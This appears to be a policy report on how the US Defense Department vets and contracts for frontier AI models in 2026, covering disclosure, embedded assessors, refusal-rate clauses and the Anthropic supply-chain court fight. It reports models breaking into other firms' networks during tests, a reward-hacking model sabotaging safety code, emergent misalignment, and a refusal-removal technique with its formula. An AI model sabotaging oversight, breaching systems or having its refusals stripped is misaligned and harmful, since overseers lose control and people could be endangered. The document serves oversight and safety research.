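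Access to training data has a similar limit. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What developers publish and what the rules require

A developer's main public account of a model is its system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. These reports used to be thinner. Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The Gemini 4 Argon report runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing in several of these areas. Timing still matters to the department, because a report published weeks late could arrive after the model has gone into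 service.

System cards describe commercial models, and none of the four companies appears to have published one for a government variant. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of Claude Gov said the models had gone through the same safety testing as other Claude models but gave no results. It also said they refuse less often when handling classified material, so the refusal figures in a commercial system card probably don't apply to them. The companies may have given the department private reports on their government variants, but outsiders couldn't judge those reports.

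The purchasing rules require little more than documentation of this kind. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies that buy large language models to obtain a usage policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers (memorandum M-26-04). The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in government AI, and that order called for exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. The requirements could therefore apply to a chatbot that fills in travel forms but not to the same company's model in a targeting platform, where the department has more reason to want the documentation.

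Congress has asked for more, but the assessment framework that it ordered in the annual defence act isn't due until June 2027.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. It requires signatories to give evaluators training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk in question, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The same paper proposes a top level of access that would add details of how the developer chose its data and give evaluators more than 20 business days. That is at least four weeks, nearly all of the department's 30-day target. The code would be of little direct help to an American military buyer because signing it is voluntary and the EU's AI Act, on which it rests, does not cover systems built exclusively for military use.

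The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, sees some models before most buyers do. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's expertise would be useful to the Defense Department, but the White House's June 2026 memorandum moved the job of writing national security tests to the security agencies, and it is unclear how much of what CAISI learns reaches the military's testers.

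Officials may also know things they have not published. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy can be reasonable here, since a public list of a military model's weaknesses would help an enemy. It also means Congress and the public have to trust the government's account of what the companies have shown it.

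### Who should judge the risks

In the 2025 agreements, the four companies promised the department advice about models that do not exist yet, which a system card can't contain. Under the contracts that The Intercept obtained, the companies were to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the contracts, the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and clear view of the next wave of models could help the department avoid strategic surprise and reduce the risks.

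Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects that this lets suppliers assess their own products. She told The Intercept that it is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes" for AI labs to become the arbiters of risks to people's lives. In her view, the companies' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favoured risks that make the companies look important, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She also asked why companies whose models had just broken into other firms' networks should help design the guardrails. She wants independent assessment, and had earlier told DefenseScoop that it has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

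She is right about the conflict of interest. A company may lose a sale by reporting a serious flaw, and may gain one by emphasising a foreign rival's progress. Her complaint about the content of the forecasts is weaker, because a forecast that serves a company's interests can still be correct. AI companies had warned for years that people might lose control of capable models, and the break-ins she cites are a small example of that.

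The companies' best reply is that nobody else has the records or knows the systems as well. Anthropic's investigation of its own break-ins supports this, because an outside critic with only the published summary could not have rerun the models. But Anthropic had most of the records in July and did not reach its harsher conclusion until September. It deserves credit for correcting itself in public, though a buyer that relied on the July account would have been misinformed for about two months.

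The companies' expertise is therefore a good reason to make them hand over and explain their records, but it does not give them a special claim to decide whether a model is safe enough for a particular military use. That decision depends partly on how much harm the department is willing to risk, which officials who answer to Congress should determine.

### Outside assessors inside the company

Putting outsiders inside the company is one way to get both the records and some independence. In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised to let outsiders examine how they train, test and deploy models, with much the same access as an employee, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this promise on September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar one.

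OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Between them they cover most of the upper part of the ladder:

- METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample intermediate versions, read transcripts from training and set its own priorities within the run.
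- Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four topics, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and shortcut-taking.

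*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes much more access than evaluators were getting at the start of the year, though Transluce wrote that it is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce's staff will see models' raw written reasoning, past transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI turned down. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

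Access to staff is the most restricted part. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She argued that employees tell assessors what the assessors have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

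OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are fair points about a pilot, and a company has reason to worry about leaks. But an engineer might mention a fault like Google's misplaced penalty in passing, while nobody would think to put it in a formal briefing. The restrictions on casual conversation could keep the assessors from getting some of their best leads.

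In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord of September 29, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He found it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord.

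On December 3 the White House announced a voluntary accord in which six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They include every company that received a frontier AI award in 2025. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

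Neither programme focuses on military use. OpenAI's assessors will concentrate on training and on use inside the company. The department should learn something from their work about the common origins of ChatGPT and ChatGPT Mil, but not about later changes made for government users. It will presumably read the same redacted reports as everyone else unless it has negotiated fuller access. An auditor would also need a security clearance and the department's permission to examine how a model behaves on classified work, and it is unclear whether any auditor will get both.

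## Contract terms and the demand for fewer refusals

The Defense Department can ask for access to developers' models and records in a contract instead of waiting for developers to offer it. A contract for an AI model can separately govern what the buyer may do with the model, how the model is disposed to behave, and what the buyer may inspect. Suppose a planner asks a model to rank enemy airfields as targets. The contract may permit the request, but the model could still refuse it or answer it badly because of how the developer trained it. The rights to testing and records that the department negotiated determine whether it can find out why.

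Most of the public argument in 2026 was about permitted use, which has the least to do with alignment.

### What "any lawful use" settles

Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War, dated January 9, 2026, gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

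The term stops a company from using its contract to forbid a lawful use, but it doesn't settle who decides what is lawful. In practice the department's own lawyers will usually decide first, often in secret.

Hegseth's order covers the model's behaviour in much less detail. He banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. These benchmarks might catch slanted answers about politics, but they would not reveal recklessness or a backdoor. The closest he came to requiring inspection of models was an instruction that suppliers document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect to them without the prime contractor's help. That makes it easier to swap one model for another, but it wouldn't show the department how a developer trained either of them.

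According to thezvi, whose account relies partly on private sources, both sides in the Anthropic negotiations believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build safeguards that deliberately refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, which is why they cared so much about the wording. thezvi does not vouch for this reading. If it is right, deliberately training a model to refuse such requests could breach the contract, but the department would have to show that the developer intended the refusals. Accidental refusals would be harder to treat as a breach, and a finding of breach would not change the model's weights.

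The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, explicitly addressed this problem in a standard AI clause it drafted in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let agencies use a system for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It explicitly did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier could therefore have complied by lifting its usage policy and turning off its filters, without removing any refusals trained into the weights.

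### How the companies' terms differ

OpenAI has published more of its contract language than its rivals, though only in excerpts. Under the published terms, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that those rules reserve for a person. On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI added language barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the department had assured it that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before using its services.

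Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold whatever the law allowed. Those limits would be much stricter than the law, which permits a lot. In her July letter, Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons and that it regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

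| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "all lawful use" clause in the 2025 contract, according to thezvi | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where lawful | No intentional surveillance, including through purchased data | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal use without a human in the decision | Not where law or department policy requires human control | Not public |
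| Published text | None from the 2025 contract's restrictions | Excerpts | None from the classified-network agreements |

OpenAI's weapons clause forbids only what law and department policy already forbid, and the department can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

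The surveillance clause is stronger because it limits the use of purchased data, which current law largely allows. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called it an improvement if both sides carry it out in good faith, then showed how a hostile lawyer might get around it. The lawyer could argue that surveillance law defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications, so analysing purchased location records wouldn't count. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuous activity, so a single search wouldn't count either. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* notes that Carson co-founded a political committee partly funded by Anthropic, but anyone can check his argument against the published wording. The point about purchased records looks weak, since the clause expressly mentions purchased data. The point about single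 searches is harder to answer, and so is the objection of a former Pentagon AI official who told The Intercept that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card".

The gap between Anthropic and the department may have been narrower than either side's public statements suggested. thezvi reports that they had agreed on most of the language. Late in the talks Anthropic offered to allow work under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but the department insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party data about Americans. If so, the department refused a limit from Anthropic that it accepted from OpenAI days later, at least on paper. Warren asked Hegseth whether any of the eight companies had received terms that Anthropic did not.

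It is also unclear how developers could enforce these terms. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke them, but ordinary defence contracts include a standard disputes clause that obliges the supplier to keep working until a dispute is resolved. Business Law Today gives this as one reason Google probably couldn't have withdrawn from Project Maven when its employees protested. The 2025 agreements are "other transactions", so a similar obligation would apply only if the parties wrote one in. The published excerpts don't show whether they did.

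### "Minimal refusal rates"

One released document, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement labelled P00003, did address how a model should behave. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines mission models as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The unredacted text does not give a number for the refusal rate or identify the kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

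The Intercept had asked the government only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, records that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version containing the phrase was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract.

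Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the news outlet to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Emil Michael, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full account of the mistake, then stopped answering. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The final text does not appear to be public.

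Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the department had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI objected. Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, made the narrower claim that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI signed a newer version on February 27, so Bliss's statement could be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks.

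Evans may well be right. Drafts and final versions often carry the same label, and the February 6 signature shows only that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003. But only the parties have seen the executed text, and one of them has already changed its account. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but everything under it is redacted.

Whether OpenAI signed a contract containing the phrase is disputed, but OpenAI says the department asked for it. It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant a model that rarely refuses legitimate military requests, a much more modest demand. OpenAI wrote on February 28 that it was not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

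### The case for fewer refusals

The department has good reasons to want a model that seldom refuses. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes. Refusing a stranger is sensible, but a targeting officer needs an answer. A medic treating nerve-agent casualties needs to ask how the agent works, and a bomb-disposal team needs to ask how to build the device in front of it. If an air-defence crew has two minutes and loses the first to a refusal, people may die. Refusals are also hard to plan around, because nobody knows which wording will trigger one.

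There is little public evidence that this has happened in an operation. thezvi wrote in March 2026 that nobody had claimed that Claude Gov refused a request it should have accepted. But Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when handling classified material, so the lack of complaints may be a result of that training. The CDC's trouble with the commercial model suggests that there might have been complaints without it.

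The weaker step is the inference that a model that rarely refuses is under the buyer's control. A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the model's answers. As an invented example, suppose a unit sends 1,000 legitimate requests to each of two models. Model A refuses 80 and gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, so it gives 874 right answers and 46 wrong ones. Model B refuses only 5 but gets 8 percent wrong, so it gives about 915 right answers and 80 wrong ones.

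Count each right answer as worth 1, each wrong answer as costing c and each refusal as costing r. Then B is the better model if

915 − 80c − 5r > 874 − 46c − 80r,

which simplifies to c < 1.2 + 2.2r. If refusals cost nothing beyond the lost answer, A is better as soon as a wrong answer does about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a refusal does as much harm as a right answer does good, B remains better until c reaches about 3.4. So urgent work does strengthen the case for B. But a wrong answer about which building to bomb can cost far more than that, and the users of B can see its 5 refusals but not its 80 errors.

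A model can also hold back without refusing. In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completions, a method it used to train GPT-5. The model gives as much help as its safety rules allow, which may be a partial or general answer, instead of either complying fully or refusing. This is often better for the user, but it lets a developer lower the refusal rate while keeping the restrictions. A buyer that counts only refusals would wrongly conclude that the restrictions had been loosened.

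A compliant model may also obey the wrong person, such as an intruder with a stolen login or someone who hid an instruction in a captured document. The department might want the model to refuse both. Mythos 5, which went furthest in the break-ins of summer 2026, would probably have scored well on a test of how rarely models refuse.

The department would get more from a contract that required separate measurements of refusals of requests it had approved in advance, partial answers to those requests, errors in the answers, and compliance with requests that a model should refuse. Testers should score errors on previously refused requests separately from other errors, because the model may have had little practice with those subjects.

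### What else changes when refusals go

To reduce refusals, a developer has to change either the model or the software around it. Removing an external filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't alter the model's other behavior. Changing the weights might alter that behavior, but experiments have produced conflicting results.

The most direct evidence for a clean removal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it read harmful and harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages. This gave them a direction r, scaled to length 1, that seemed to carry the decision to refuse. They then removed that direction from the internal activity x:

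x′ = x − (r · x)r

The altered models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though they did worse on a test of truthfulness. A developer can apparently remove most refusals without damaging a model's ability, but those tests were not designed to detect reckless behaviour by an agent with tools.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) raised more concern by showing that narrow training can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics. The retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time on a set of open-ended questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. In a version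 *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50 percent for some models.

The same study contains evidence that training a model to drop its refusals does not corrupt it in the same way. It also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests. These complied far more often than the insecure-code models did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests. These results are a good reason not to use refusal as a measure of broader alignment, or the reverse.

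The meaning of the training examples seems to matter more than their subject. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not produce broad misalignment. Anthropic and Redwood Research found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12 percent of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

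These results suggest that training a military model on examples in which an authorised user has a clear and lawful purpose should be safer than rewarding it for answering anything. This is an inference, since nobody has published such an experiment on a government variant. If the training does cause misalignment, the developer may be able to repair it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could restore a misaligned model's behaviour. But someone would first have to notice the misalignment, and a test that counts refusals would not reveal it.

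### Clauses that would bear on alignment

A buyer that wants to catch such side effects needs notice of changes, the right to test and some access to records. GSA's clause is the most developed public example of such terms. GSA rewrote the clause twice and issued the final version as a temporary departure from its own regulations, effective October 19, 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause matters to the Defense Department mainly when the department buys through GSA. The department negotiated its agreements with the frontier developers separately, but it could borrow the clause's terms.

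**Notice of changes.** A supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less accurate or truthful. A developer that cut its model's refusals would therefore probably have to report it. The list does not cover a new, undisclosed guardrail of the kind Harlow warned the court about, unless it also degrades performance. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified the change, and a developer can't report misalignment it hasn't found.

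The March draft of the GSA clause gave suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, as defined in federal information security law. That definition covers a data breach, but probably not a misleading answer from a model. The final clause requires suppliers to report material violations of the clause itself within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Neither duty clearly covers misbehaviour in the developer's own tests, where the break-ins of 2026 happened. A reporting duty would serve alignment better if it covered serious unauthorised actions by any model closely related to the one supplied, wherever they occurred.

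**Testing and acceptance.** The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The March draft let it use its own benchmarks and keep them secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train towards the test. The draft also asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to keep the old version available alongside a new one for at least 30 days after a major update, or 15 after a minor one. These rights are useful, but they concern the finished system and give no access to weights or training runs. The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. An agency that can't work without the model may find it hard to use this right.

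**Records.** In March GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", such as system cards and known limitations, so suppliers would not have had to write anything new. By June the proposal had an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suppliers have a legitimate interest in this exception, because their training methods are valuable to competitors. But the settings that revealed Google's misplaced penalty are the kind of record a company would call a trade secret. A contract could let a few cleared auditors read such records on the developer's premises, without giving the department a copy.

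Intellectual property is the hardest part. Under the March draft, the government would own any customisation made for it, including the results of further training, and the supplier would keep the base model. If the base weights are W and further training changes them by ΔW, the model in service runs on W + ΔW. The government would own ΔW but could not use it without W. The draft also told suppliers to delete customisations from their systems when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. An agency could therefore own the customisation but have no way to run the tuned model.

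The Defense Department has had this problem before. Business Law Today cites a 2006 finding by congressional auditors that missing rights to technical data had limited the military's plans for maintaining aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. The usual data rights cover operating and maintaining equipment, but generally not upgrading it. The department now seeks upgrade rights too, under guidance issued in August 2025, a month after the frontier AI awards. Upgrading these models means retraining them, which requires access to the weights.

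In the 2026 defence authorization act, Congress ordered security standards for companies that supply AI to the department, in addition to the assessment framework due in June 2027. The standards cover risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft (section 1513). They could make it less likely that an outsider corrupts a model, but they do not address a developer that follows every security rule and still trains a model badly. A documentation standard helps only if contracts require suppliers to meet it.

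The department may have already negotiated stronger terms than any of these. Other transaction agreements let it ask for almost anything, and the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment could contain audit rights, notice periods or neither.

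## Whether a developer's training can count as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026, after failing to get the contract terms it wanted from Anthropic, the Defense Department went beyond switching suppliers. It used two laws against compromised technology to shut Anthropic out of its systems, including those that other contractors build. The department came to argue in court that these laws cover a developer that shapes its model through training and objects to some lawful military uses. Every frontier developer shapes its models through training, so whether this argument holds also matters to the department's other suppliers.

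### From contract talks to exclusion

Talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025 and stalled over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Michael, Amodei defended these limits partly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that, in surveillance work, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

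Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and never called the models unsafe or vulnerable to compromise. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threats make more sense as a way to pressure Anthropic in a negotiation.

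Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors. Michael dated his four-page risk memo March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here" on contract language.

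### Two definitions of the same risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in section 4713 of title 41. Lin's order quotes the first statute's definition of supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes most of the second statute's definition. It is a critique from a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic.

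| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do it? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect? | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
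| Which court reviewed the designation? | The federal district court in Northern California | The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |

"Adversary" and "subvert" both suggest an enemy working in secret. The 2018 law drops "adversary", so an American company with no foreign ties can clearly fall under it. It is less clear whether changing "subvert" to "manipulate" also extends the law to open, well-meant conduct. "Manipulate" can mean dishonest tampering or skilled handling, but here it comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, which suggests the dishonest meaning.

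Section 3252 also has narrow effects. Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override the usual contracting process and protect the most sensitive military systems. The statute gives the secretary no authority over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business. The secretary must also find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

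### From remote shutdown to unpredictability

Michael originally feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation, but his evidence for this was mostly about the company's attitude. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

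Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later traced this claim to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The department had good reason to reject an arrangement in which a commander could have to phone a software company during a mission, but it needed only a different contract or supplier to do so.

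After the government backed away from the claim about a remote shutdown, its lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" an updated version of the model before delivering it. In one filing they wrote that, whatever the contract said, the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral judgements.

At the appeal hearing on May 19, the argument shifted again, this time to a risk that doesn't require anyone to plan sabotage. According to Axios, Judge Gregory Katsas proposed setting aside the kill switch and the heated rhetoric: "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable." Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested this unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in the vendor, was enough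 to justify the decision.

### The argument at its strongest

The government argues that the model is opaque, that Anthropic shapes each version through training, and that the department can't keep using the same version for years. Anthropic also objects to two kinds of lawful use, and told the court that giving up its limits on them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders set it up. The government therefore argues that a future version might refuse a lawful task or do it badly, and that the department might find out only in combat.

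The claims about opacity and training are true, but they apply to every frontier developer. The claim about objections is specific to Anthropic, but the company had so far expressed those objections in a contract. They would make the model itself a risk only if Anthropic also trained the same limits into it. The department could decline the new version if Anthropic did this openly. Doing it secretly would be sabotage, and the government's only stated reasons to expect that were the company's stubbornness and its criticism in the press.

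A prediction doesn't need the same proof as an accusation, though, so the department doesn't have to wait for a model to fail in battle before it stops relying on the supplier. If two suppliers' models are equally hard to inspect and one supplier has said it considers some of the department's missions wrong, it is reasonable to prefer the other. This is a good argument for not buying from Anthropic, but nobody in the litigation said the department had to buy from it.

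The government's best reason for using a special statute is that Claude would have remained in products contractors build for the department even if the department had stopped buying it directly. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf products, which might cover the commercial version of Claude. The department's lawyers raised the subcontractor problem in court, but Michael's memo did not mention it.

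Hegseth kept Claude in service for a transition of up to six months, which fits some versions of the argument better than others. The delay would be reckless if he expected Anthropic to shut Claude off during a war, but it makes sense if the danger lies in the next version, because the copies already running are safe enough. If new versions are the danger, though, there was little urgency, because the department could have refused them and heard Anthropic's side before excluding the company.

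### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a public position on contract terms. She thought the designation failed even with the greatest deference to the government, because the government had no articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. She wrote that the statute would place no real limit on the secretary if a supplier became an adversary whenever officials found it too difficult to trust.

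The government had also skipped most of the required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had considered any. Hegseth sent six identically worded notices to Congress that did not discuss alternatives. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation.

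Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. For two years no one had called Anthropic's restrictions a security risk, and officials first raised that possibility after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. Lin was also struck by the government's later treatment of Anthropic. In April White House officials discussed collaborating on the new Mythos model, and according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it.

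This last point shows that the government did not act as if Anthropic were a saboteur. It is weaker evidence against a more limited worry, because an agency might use Mythos to find holes in its own software and still not want Claude involved in choosing targets. But the government offered no evidence to explain why it would treat the two uses differently.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeal, made the main objection to the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The uncertainty is real, but the department could avoid it, because Lin's order did not require it to buy from Anthropic or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

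Her technical conclusions are less secure because they depend heavily on the government having submitted so little evidence about the limits of its own tests.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537 (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion during the appeal. They had weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

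The majority relied mainly on two definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a supply-chain risk exists if any person might arrange or control a product so that it declines to allow something. Training a model to refuse certain requests fits that description well. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were good, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

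This also explains how Anthropic could win the technical argument about deployed models and still lose the case. The law firm Jones Walker had thought the technical rationale for the designation would fail if the appeals judges read the record as Lin did, but Lin's finding was about what Anthropic could do after delivery. The majority placed the manipulation before delivery, in the training of each new version, and thought the department could not avoid new versions by keeping old ones.

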